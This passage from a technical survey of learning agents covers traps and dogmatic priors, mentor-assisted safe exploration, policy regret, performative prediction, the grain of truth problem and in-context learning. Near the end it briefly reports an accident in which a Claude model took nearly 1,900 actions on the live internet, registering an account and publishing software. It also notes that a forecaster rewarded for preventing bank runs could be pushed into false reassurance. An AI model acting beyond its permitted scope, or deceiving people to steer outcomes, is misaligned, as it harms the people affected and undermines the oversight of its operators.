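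Experience can't change this, because as long as the agent obeys, the two components of the mixture make identical predictions and their relative weights stay the same. The agent's forecasts of what it will see are also exactly as good as the original prior's, and they still satisfy the Solomonoff prior's bound on total error.

A prior that works well for prediction can therefore be disastrous for action. The programming language behind this dogmatic prior can run any ordinary program with seven extra bits, which adds at most seven bits to a predictor's total loss but can determine everything an agent does. With a suitable dogmatic prior, an agent rewarded for predicting a sequence of bits might get only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing. Leike and Hutter also rule out Pareto optimality as a useful standard, because every policy meets it. This much weaker standard requires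 only that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. For any policy and any rival, there is an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

Defenders of AIXI can object that the dogmatic prior is contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that its language is unnatural, but they note that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They report that Markus Müller looked for a stable way to weight languages by how easily they simulate one another and found that none exists. The problem also doesn't require an extreme prior. In the gamble between a sure 0.5 and an untried action, an agent that gives Hell a 51% chance will never try the action, just like one that gives it a 99% chance.

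A predictor keeps receiving data that correct a bad prior. When mistakes are irreversible, an agent whose prior is too pessimistic about an action avoids it, and so never gets the data that would correct the prior. If the prior is too optimistic, the data arrive only after the damage is done. The agent therefore needs another way to learn about dangerous actions.

### Asking for help

Kosoy points out that for any task people can already do, somebody has the necessary knowledge. That knowledge is hard to give to the agent because people often can't write down what they know. In her approach, delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. In Heaven or Hell, the agent would delegate the first action.

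The advisor can be mediocre, as long as it never takes an action that destroys long-run value and, in every state, has some minimum chance of taking the best action. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor. It regularly picks one at random according to their current weights, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks that the advisor could take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list, and if not, it lets the advisor act instead.

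Kosoy proves that if one of the hypotheses is true, regret grows at most as the 3/4 power of the agent's effective lifetime, and the number of delegated decisions as the 1/4 power. If the agent lives 16 times as long, the bound on regret is eight times as large and the typical number of delegations doubles. Regret is measured against the best policy from the start, so an agent stuck in Hell still has high regret even if it does the best it can there. Both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses, and 100 times as many hypotheses makes the bound on regret about 1,000 times as large. The proof covers only worlds with a finite number of states.

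Cohen and colleagues tested a similar idea in a simulated grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Their agent, Mentee, asked the mentor to choose its move whenever it expected to learn enough from the result, which was about 7% of the time. Over 20 runs, it earned more reward on average than its mentor, and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But Mentee relies on the mentor only for exploration, so it could still walk into a trap while doing what it wrongly believes is best.

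### Pessimism

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent cautious about its own plans too. The agent takes its highest-weighted world-models until together they hold a fraction $\beta$ of the total weight, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models. It asks its mentor to act if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy has a worst case of zero.

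They prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its probability of asking for help approaches zero. These results again compare the two from wherever the agent happens to be, so they would hold in Hell. Protection comes from a separate theorem about events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$ that is simple enough for the agent's models to recognize, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

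$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world-model $\mu$. The proof uses a second model that agrees with $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant $c_E$ is this model's weight as a fraction of $\mu$'s. No evidence can separate the two models before $E$ happens. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the second model is always among those the agent considers, so causing $E$ has a worst case of zero reward. The agent then does something else or lets the mentor decide.

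This makes good use of the mechanism behind the dogmatic prior. In both cases, the agent holds back because it can't rule out a hell without acting. But the pessimistic agent has a mentor who may act anyway. If the mentor causes $E$ and the rewards continue, the model that predicted Hell is refuted.

The theorem's main attraction is that the designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it. But the agent treats all novelty alike. If the event were merely the arrival of round 1,000, a pessimistic enough agent would ask the mentor what to do in that round. The agent may also have to be extremely pessimistic. If $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are each 1/1,000, a 99% guarantee requires it to consider models that together hold all but one hundred-millionth of the weight. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent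 takes over. That works only if the true model is in the class, and computing the weights is intractable for any rich class.

### Learning the mentor instead of the world

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that does not use a model of the world. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. It aims to get through all $T$ rounds without a catastrophe about as reliably as the mentor would. This is stricter than the usual aim of making mistakes in a shrinking share of rounds, because 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds is a small share, but a single mistake may cause a catastrophe.

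The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi^m(s)$ is what the mentor would do there, then for some constant $L$,

$$\big|\,\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\,\big| \;\leq\; L\,\|s-s'\|$$

Advice the mentor gave in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also good for a 3.1 mm spot.

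This assumption isn't enough, even with a perfectly safe mentor. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation. In each, one of two actions is safe, and there is no pattern to which. The wrong action has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that lives for a million rounds and asks 1,000 questions learns about at most a tenth of the kinds, so it chooses wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose rate of asking shrinks toward zero, if it lives long enough, there is a problem like this one in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

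The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. If a driver brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some unknown distance, the VC dimension is 1, because no such rule brakes for one obstacle but not for a nearer one. The theorem also requires either some randomness in which situations arise or a stricter measure of simplicity, so that an adversary can't keep choosing the most confusing situation.

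The agent learns to predict the mentor by exponential weighting. It also asks before acting if it has never heard the mentor recommend the predicted action in a similar situation. The learning makes wrong predictions rare, and these extra questions limit the harm from each one, because the agent only follows advice the mentor gave in a similar situation. As a result, the total added risk of catastrophe shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows, and so does the rate of asking.

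The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also seek high reward in a world with infinitely many states, where actions can have permanent effects. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when each acts separately from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$. The proof divides regret into two parts. One measures how much worse the agent's situations are than the mentor's, and the other measures how much worse its actions are in those situations. Both parts stay small if the agent rarely departs from the mentor, and only in ways that are nearly as safe, because its course then stays close to the mentor's.

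### The price of many dimensions

If $n$ numbers describe a situation, then regret and the number of questions both grow at most in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

apart from logarithmic and other factors. This is sublinear for every $n$, but only barely so when $n$ is large. Ignoring those factors, the bound on questions works out as follows.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of the first million rounds spent asking | Rounds until the share falls to 1% |
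|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{404}$ |

The agent has to ask the mentor about every region of the space it visits. Covering a single range in steps of a tenth takes about ten questions, but covering every combination of ten such ranges takes about ten billion. The agent would need fewer if it visited only a small part of the space or if, as Plaut and colleagues suggest, it started with a large record of the mentor's past decisions.

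A better description of the situation could also reduce $n$, but it has to put situations close together only when the same action is safe in both. If the cancer risk jumps for spots above 3 mm, a good description would treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm as far apart. The agent needs to measure these distances perfectly, although it doesn't need to construct the description itself. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

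### Whether this is realizability again

Plaut and colleagues use "realizability" for the assumption that the class of policies contains the mentor's. The results of Kosoy and of Cohen and Hutter require both the mentor's policy and the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses. All of these results therefore require a true hypothesis about at least the mentor's policy.

An embedded agent, though, needs to know only what the mentor would do in each situation, not why it is safe. A learner driver can copy an instructor's braking without knowing anything about friction. Because the mentor is only one part of the world, it is far more plausible that a hypothesis class contains a correct description of the mentor's behavior than an exact description of the universe.

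It is still a strong assumption. The theorems treat the mentor as a fixed rule that depends only on what the agent can see. A surgeon may act on the feel of the tissue, which a camera doesn't show, and will cut differently after 12 hours on duty or after reading a new study.

A relative guarantee about the mentor may not be enough for the agent. Suppose that the best policy in its class disagrees with the mentor in 1% of rounds. An agent that did exactly as well would depart from the mentor 10,000 times in a million rounds. The usual regret bounds, which grow as $\sqrt{T}$, don't require the class to contain the mentor's policy, but Plaut and colleagues report that these bounds are too weak for the last step of the proof. This doesn't rule out a different proof.

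In return, the agent gets a guarantee about what happens in the world, relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent may have about the same chance. Cohen and Hutter add that asking mentors what they would do is safer than having them approve the agent's proposals, because a mentor may fail to recognize a dangerous plan that they would never have come up with.

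The mentor also has to know which action leads to Heaven. Surgeons and drivers mostly know, because earlier surgeons and drivers made mistakes that others survived to learn from. If nobody has faced a decision before and one mistake would be irreversible for everyone, the mentor would have to rely on a prior too. An agent that matched the mentor would then do no better than that prior allowed.

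## What happens when the world responds to the agent

The mentors in those proofs follow a fixed rule whatever the agent does, but rivals, customers and voters change their behavior in response to what an agent does or predicts. Regret and accuracy then become harder to interpret, because both are calculated from data the agent helped to produce.

### A defector with no regret

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a learner plays 100 rounds against tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

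| Learner's play | Learner earns | Best single move against the same recorded moves | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 104 | 0 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 500 | 200 |

The defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99. Tit for tat defected in those 99 rounds, so cooperating against the same moves would have earned nothing in them, and the defector has no regret. The cooperator earns almost three times as much in total but has a regret of 2 per round, because defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 5 each time instead of 3.

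Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, use this game to show that standard methods for combining expert advice never learn the value of cooperating. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, point out that if both players keep their regret low, their play can settle only on mutual defection.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, trace the problem to the comparison used to define regret. The usual formula compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by making different moves while the opponent still responded to its actual ones. An algorithm can even lower its regret by finding a move that makes the opponent punish everything it might do next, because the alternatives then look as bad as its own choice.

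They propose policy regret instead. Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward in round $t$ after the learner has taken actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. Policy regret is

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a,\dots,a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big]$$

The first term is what the learner would have earned by taking action $a$ from the start, with the opponent responding to those actions. The defector's policy regret is 300 − 104 = 196, and the cooperator's is zero. The infra-Bayesian agent in the Newcomb test made the same kind of comparison when it considered how the predictor would respond to each policy.

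### When policy regret can be small

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari's proof uses an opponent that identifies the learner's most likely first move and, if the learner makes it, punishes the learner in every later round. With two moves to choose from, the learner has at least an even chance of this happening. The setup is the same as in Heaven or Hell, with an opponent in place of the trap. The usual regret is zero even when the learner is punished, because every move then does equally badly.

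The learner can do better if the opponent's response depends only on the learner's last few moves. The learner can then repeat each move for a whole block of rounds and give an ordinary algorithm the average result, as if the block were a single round. Against tit for tat, a block of 100 rounds of cooperation averages at least 2.97 per round, and a block of defection at most 1.04, so the algorithm soon learns to cooperate. If the original algorithm's regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, its policy regret with suitable blocks grows as $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would require blocks of about 100 and give a policy regret of about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the original algorithm's regret. Later work proved that no method can improve on this rate if the learner sees only the results of its own moves.

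Poland and Hutter had used a similar idea, giving each chosen expert control for longer and longer periods. Their experts could include every program, weighted by length as in the Solomonoff prior. If a program could restore the best conditions within a fixed number of steps, as cooperating does with tit for tat, the learner eventually does as well as that program. But they describe a Hell that an agent can leave only by behaving well for as many rounds as the game has already lasted, and their learner explores so much that it almost surely ends up there for good. The guarantee is also very slow to take effect, because the bound on regret includes a high power of the inverse of a strategy's starting weight, which is $2^{-500}$ for a strategy that takes 500 bits to write down.

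An opponent with a long memory can make even long trials uninformative. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) describes a learner, Alice, who follows each expert for a period she chooses. If her partner Bob knows her strategy completely, he can ensure that she learns nothing about how well an expert would eventually perform, however long the period.

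Policy regret as defined above compares the learner only with an agent that repeats one action. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) compares the learner with fixed policies, which can respond to what has happened. Liu and colleagues also let the comparison strategy change over time. Their measure correctly assigns low regret to two players who both use tit for tat.

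Liu and colleagues prove that keeping this regret low requires limits on how fast the comparison strategy changes and on how well both it and the opponents remember the past. Restricting memory to the last round isn't enough. For example, an opponent that defects whenever either player defected in the previous round will defect forever after a single defection, because each of its defections triggers the next. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of earlier rounds fades exponentially, which rules out permanent retaliation much as other theorists rule out traps. Strictly, the assumption also excludes tit for tat, but not a version that sometimes makes the other move at random.

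Low policy regret can also conflict with low regret of the usual kind. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which the learner gets 1/2 for making the same move three times in a row, 1 for changing its move after two identical ones, and nothing if its previous two moves differed. A learner that always makes the same move earns 1/2 per round, the best possible average. But changing would have earned 1 in any single round, so its regret by the usual measure is 1/2 per round. Keeping that regret low requires earning almost nothing. Low regret and high reward conflicted in a similar way in the Simplified Adversarial Offer.

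This conflict disappears when both players use standard low-regret algorithms, because these algorithms adjust slowly. But the players won't necessarily cooperate. If both are defecting, a few rounds of cooperation by one hardly affect the other, so neither has much policy regret over a short memory. An agent can account correctly for its opponent's responses and still get a payoff of 1 per round if the opponent responds too slowly to make cooperation worthwhile.

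### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts. Suppose depositors read a daily forecast of the chance of a run on their bank. If the forecast is 10%, most of them leave their money where it is, and the chance of a run is 10%. If it is 90%, they line up to withdraw their money, and the chance is 90%. A forecaster who always says 10% is therefore calibrated, and so is one who always says 90%. Both also have an expected squared error of 0.09. The depositors would much prefer the first forecaster, but neither calibration nor squared error reflects that preference.

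Other forecasts are self-defeating. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there are few infections. Otherwise it does nothing and there are many, so no forecast can be right. The paper proposes a separate forecast for each policy, many infections without distancing and few with it, which is correct whatever the government does. As in decision markets, though, the forecast for a policy the government never chooses is not tested.

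The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that self-defeating forecasts make accurate economic prediction impossible in general. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that a correct public forecast can exist. For example, if the chance of the event changes smoothly as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, some forecast must equal the chance it produces. Their proofs didn't provide an efficient way to find that forecast, and the argument fails if the response jumps, as the government's does.

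Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that randomizing solves both problems. In his example, the event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. No single forecast is right. But suppose a forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 50% and 50.1%. The event then happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49.1% after the second, so the average forecast and the overall frequency are both 50.05%. Any test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike will find almost no error.

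Perdomo proves that a forecaster can achieve this kind of calibration however people respond. It can run an existing algorithm for calibrated forecasting and then choose at random among the forecasting rules the algorithm has used. But in the example, the calibrated forecaster has a squared error of about 0.25, which is the worst possible. Always forecasting 0% would be slightly miscalibrated, because the event would then happen 1% of the time, but the squared error would be only 0.01.

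### Stable models and optimal ones

The field that studies such effects takes its name from *Performative Prediction* (2020), which distinguishes two things a forecaster might aim for. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results when people use model $\theta$, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's loss on an observation $z$. A model $\theta_S$ is stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, and a model $\theta_O$ is optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would produce:

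$$\theta_S \in \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big] \qquad\qquad \theta_O \in \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Stability and optimality differ in the same way as the two kinds of regret. Against tit for tat, always defecting is stable and always cooperating is optimal. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there can be several stable models. An optimal model need not be stable.

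Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that ordinary learning leads to approximate stability. If an algorithm has low regret and we choose at random among the models it has used, no single model would have a much lower expected loss on the data that this random choice produces. With a regret of 1,000 after a million rounds, the difference is at most 0.001. The theorem makes no assumptions about how people respond.

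Their simplest example resembles the Covid forecast. A forecaster who always predicts whatever happened last time alternates between 0 and 1 and is wrong every time. One who predicts the average of all past outcomes settles close to 1/2, which is also optimal in this case. Abrupt responses also occur in practice. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin that graduation rates jump at the cutoff.

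A stable model can be much worse than the optimal one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the gap is arbitrarily large, and others in which methods for finding stable models converge to the worst model available. Perdomo's calibrated forecaster has the same fault, and he proves that sufficiently strong calibration implies stability. Optimality is harder to check than stability because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), data collected under one model are generally not enough to determine how another would perform once people used it.

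To find the optimal model, an agent would have to know how people would respond to forecasts it has never made. This favors truth-tracking, but accurate forecasts of what actually happens don't provide that knowledge. The choice of loss matters too, because forecasts of 10% and 90% for the bank run are equally good if the loss includes only squared error. Perdomo notes that the loss could include the outcome itself. But a forecaster trained to prevent bank runs would have a reason to say whatever keeps depositors calm, even if it was false.

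### The grain of truth problem

To forecast another learner, an agent needs a model of that learner, and the learner's behavior may depend on its own model of the agent. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this problem in 1993 with Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game. Each player knows the payoffs, has a prior over the other players' strategies, and plays a best response to its current beliefs. If every prior contains a grain of truth, merging of opinions makes the players' forecasts of the game accurate. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

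Priors that satisfy the condition are hard to find. Each player's strategy is a best response to its own prior, so the other players' priors must include these best responses, which in turn depend on priors about those other players. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes the grain of truth problem as the search for a reasonably large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

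Even a small class of strategies can contain best responses to its own members. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such class consists of all strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects if that happens sooner, and then defect forever. A player who is sure that the other will start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, and that strategy is also in the class. But this class suits only one game, and it leaves out tit for tat.

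A version of Putnam's argument applies to larger classes. In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin. Alice wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose Alice's learning method is a deterministic program in the class, and that for every program in the class, the class also contains one that runs it and shows the opposite side. If Bob uses the program that does this to Alice's, she loses every round, so she never learns to predict his strategy even though it is in the class. A deterministic program that could learn to predict the whole class would therefore have to be outside it.

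John Nachbar proved several impossibility results about Bayesian players. Kosoy and Pathak conclude from these that a strategy with low regret against everything in a class may not itself belong to the class. If Alice and Bob both use low-regret strategies outside the class, each faces an opponent that their hypotheses don't include.

### How reflective oracles avoid contradiction

Alice could avoid losing every round by tossing her coin. Reflective oracles extend this idea to every query a program might make about itself or other programs. A program can query the oracle about whether some machine, which may use the same oracle, will output "heads" with probability greater than $p$. If the true probability is $q$, the oracle must return yes when $q > p$ and no when $q < p$. When $q = p$, it may answer at random, with any probability of yes.

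Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of showing heads is greater than 1/2, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the oracle always returned yes, the machine would always show tails, and if it always returned no, the machine would always show heads, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the probability of heads is exactly 1/2, and at 1/2 the oracle may answer at random. This is the only consistent solution, and it is a fixed point, like a forecast that remains correct after people have read it. Some machines may never produce an output, and the oracle has to assign the missing probability to the possible outputs in a consistent way.

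Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that a program can compute using one such oracle. This class includes every ordinary computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with beliefs over this class satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition, so their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, this means they learn to randomize, although Bayes' rule does not require it.

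A second result covers players who don't know what game they are in. They use Thompson sampling, so like Kosoy's delegating agent, they act on a hypothesis picked at random with probability proportional to its weight. In every computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is within any chosen margin of the best response approaches one over time. Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee doesn't protect players from traps.

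These strategies are limit-computable, which means a program can approach them but, as with the Solomonoff prior's forecasts, nobody can tell when it is close. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein had already used reflective oracles in 2016 to prove convergence in unknown games. But Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the earlier paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

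### Agents that also predict themselves

Mutual defection can be a Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so consistent beliefs don't guarantee a good result. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to build agents that predict their own actions along with everything else.

This makes a difference when two copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other player's will defect, because defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the other player does. An agent that forecasts itself and its copy together can treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice. It expects a payoff of 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. Philosophers call the first approach causal decision theory and the second evidential decision theory, and they disagree about which is rational.

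The copies cooperate because they are alike, whereas cooperating with tit for tat benefits an agent because tit for tat responds to what the agent does. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent whose prior favors short programs will expect some similarity between itself and other agents. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the same code can describe both similar agents.

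They prove that such agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its actions relate to those of others. The equilibrium is subjective in that these beliefs can stay wrong about untried actions, as the gambler's did about the better slot machine. For example, an agent that wrongly expected its copy to defect whatever it did would defect too, and its copy would then defect as expected.

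### Whether the problem is solved

Wyeth and colleagues say they have solved the grain of truth problem. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), citing work on reflective oracles, say there has been some recent progress but the problem is still open. They say a "general and natural" class that contains its own learner is still missing.

The two papers don't disagree about the theorem. Wyeth and colleagues set out to show that a wide class with the required property exists, and theirs includes every computable strategy. Kosoy and Pathak don't explain what makes a class natural, but their paper is about learners that run in polynomial time, and the reflective-oracle class goes far beyond polynomial time. Its members depend on the choice of oracle, and every player has to consult the same one. When a game has several equilibria, the shared oracle may partly coordinate the players, which real strangers would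 have to do for themselves.

An embedded agent needs a solution to the stricter version of the problem. For example, two trading programs with a millisecond per decision can't rely on approximations that converge at an unknown rate. They would need a class of fast strategies and a fast learner for that class. Matching pennies suggests that the learner would have to randomize, and Oesterheld and colleagues' result on time limits suggests that it would have to run slightly longer than the strategies it learns about. Neither result rules out an approximate solution.

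Kosoy and Pathak's own approach is to use hypotheses that describe only part of how the environment behaves. Alice might assume only that Bob will cooperate at least 90% of the time after rounds in which she cooperates. This could be true whether Bob is playing tit for tat, a forgiving person or a learning program, and Alice wouldn't have to model how he makes decisions. But Bob may be a learner with a similar assumption about Alice, and determining whether both assumptions would then be true is a smaller version of the same problem.

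## Whether the problem matters for agents built on deep learning

Engineers train a large neural network by adjusting its parameters until it does well on training data, then test it on data they held back. They don't give it a list of hypotheses to update by Bayes' rule. The network can pass the test even if no setting of its parameters describes the world correctly, so the lack of a true hypothesis may seem like a problem only for theorists.

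### Judging a network by its results

Held-out testing provides its own guarantee. Suppose a network gets 3% of 10,000 held-out examples wrong. With 95% confidence, its true error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of 3%, if future examples come independently from the same source. The guarantee holds even if the network completely misrepresents what produces the examples. If the source changes, engineers can collect new examples and retrain.

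Large networks are also flexible, so their designers rarely have to choose between two wrong models of a coin. Agents built on them already act competently in worlds they can't represent exactly. The AI company Anthropic describes a 2026 run in which one of its Claude models took almost 1,900 actions, many on the live internet, where it registered an account and published software. The run was a serious accident, but an incompetent agent couldn't have caused it. GPT-6 Astra also showed competence when it found an improved regret bound for robust bandits.

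However, the guarantee from held-out testing covers only conditions like those in the test, and it no longer holds if people respond to what the network does. It also doesn't extend easily to agents. Engineers can score a million candidate networks on the same 10,000 examples, and the margin of error that covers all of them at once is still only about 3 points. But a million policies for an agent may lead to a million different situations, so testing one may reveal nothing about the others, as in the example of the combination lock with 20 presses. Kosoy and Pathak report that best-in-class guarantees are usually statistically intractable in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its actions. A reasonable amount of data is known to be enough only for very simple problems.

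They note that even for prediction from fixed examples, matching the best hypothesis in a class is computationally intractable for many natural problems, although learning is easy if the class contains the truth. Deep learning often works well on such problems anyway. This success is good evidence about the tasks people have tried, but no known theorem extends it to other tasks.

### A world too big to finish learning

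In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named the idea that the world is bigger than any agent in it the "big world hypothesis". Lewandowski and colleagues explain that an agent in such a world may not have the capacity to learn the best fixed solution. On this view, an agent that can't learn the truth should keep adjusting its approximation to its current circumstances rather than settle on a single best one. For example, a delivery robot with only enough memory for a detailed map of one district would do better to relearn the map as it moves than to keep a blurred map of the whole city.

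In the model that Lewandowski and colleagues use, where the agent is a finite patch of a larger computation, its inputs and outputs pass through the patch's edge. They prove that the agent is then in the same position as one facing a partly hidden environment with infinitely many states. To measure how well the agent keeps adapting, they define its interactivity as

$$K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

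Here "past" and "future" are records of the agent's observations and actions, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the future record, either from nothing or with the past record as input. If the next stretch of behavior takes a 1,000-bit program to print from nothing but a 200-bit program given the past, the agent's interactivity is 800 bits. Interactivity is close to zero for an agent that repeats one action, because its future is simple, and for an agent that acts on coin tosses, because its past doesn't help predict its future.

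No program can compute $K$ in general, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. One copy of a predictor stops learning while another continues, and the agent's score is how much continued learning reduces the squared error. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent seeking a high score is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. The second result follows almost directly from the measure, since an agent that stops learning scores zero by definition, so it doesn't show that continual learning helps on ordinary tasks.

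In the test, the agent had no outside world and saw only its own last action before choosing the next. The test compared two kinds of deep network for choosing actions. One was an ordinary nonlinear network, built from units that output zero whenever their input is negative, and the other was a linear network without such units. The linear network learned to produce waves that kept changing shape, which a predictor could follow only by continuing to learn. It sustained its score, which rose slightly when the network was wider and a lot when it had more layers. The nonlinear network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure.

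The nonlinear network probably did worse because of how it learned, since its class contained a good policy. Apart from a final rescaling that both versions used, a deep linear network can compute only linear functions, and a nonlinear network of similar size can compute those and many others. Lewandowski and colleagues connect the result to loss of plasticity, in which networks become less able to learn after long training. This weakens the argument that engineers can always retrain, at least if they keep training the same network. But the test didn't include starting again with a new network, and its agent observed only itself, which is very different from a robot in a city.

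### When the true task is outside the training mixture

A language model can also adapt without changing its parameters, by using information in its current input. Researchers study this with small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They train a transformer on many sequences, each from a different source drawn from a known mixture. They can then compare its forecasts with those of an ideal Bayesian that uses the mixture as its prior.

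When the new source belongs to the mixture, the two agree closely. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) found that a transformer closely tracked the ideal Bayesian and identified the right family of tasks after a few examples. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that the ideal predictor concentrates its weight around the true task as examples accumulate. The proof assumes that the task had positive weight in training, which is the grain-of-truth condition with the training data in place of the prior.

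Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested what happens outside the mixture. Their sequences used 64 labels arranged in an 8-by-8 grid. In training, the row of the next label depended only on the current row, and the column only on the current column. For the test, they scrambled the labels, so rows and columns were no longer independent. A Bayesian who is certain of the independence can't learn the new pattern, however long the sequence. If $U$ and $V$ are the current row and column, $U'$ and $V'$ are the next ones, and $H$ is entropy (the average number of bits needed to encode something), the Bayesian's extra loss per label approaches

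$$H(U' \mid U) + H(V' \mid V) - H(U', V' \mid U, V)$$

In the harder of two settings, this was 2.237 bits more than the loss of a predictor that knew the source. After 1,024 labels, the ideal Bayesian's extra loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309, so the transformer typically gave the next label about a fifth of its true probability. Larger transformers were closer to the Bayesian after 32 labels, so more capacity mainly made them imitate a reasoner with a false model more closely.

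In another test, the source changed partway through a sequence, which never happened in training. An ideal Bayesian that is sure the source is fixed keeps counting the evidence from before the change. Hundreds of labels later, the transformer's extra loss from the change was 0.350 bits per label, close to the 0.345 that the Bayesian calculation had predicted.

These are missing hypotheses in much the same sense as the alternating pattern that Laplace's rule could never learn. Training on a wider mixture can supply them, but someone has to realize in advance that the labels might be scrambled. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences that each had a smaller, freshly scrambled grid of 16 labels. After 1,024 labels, the eight-layer transformers had an extra loss of about 0.040 bits, close to the ideal Bayesian's 0.038.

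Other transformers have gone beyond their training mixture without such help. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions of ten inputs. Each function corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space, and they used only directions within some angle of a fixed one. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the transformers did well only within their training range, but when it was larger, they did about equally well in every direction. An ideal Bayesian with the training range as its prior can't do this, since it gives the other directions zero probability, and the transformers did better than it on those directions because they had failed to copy it.

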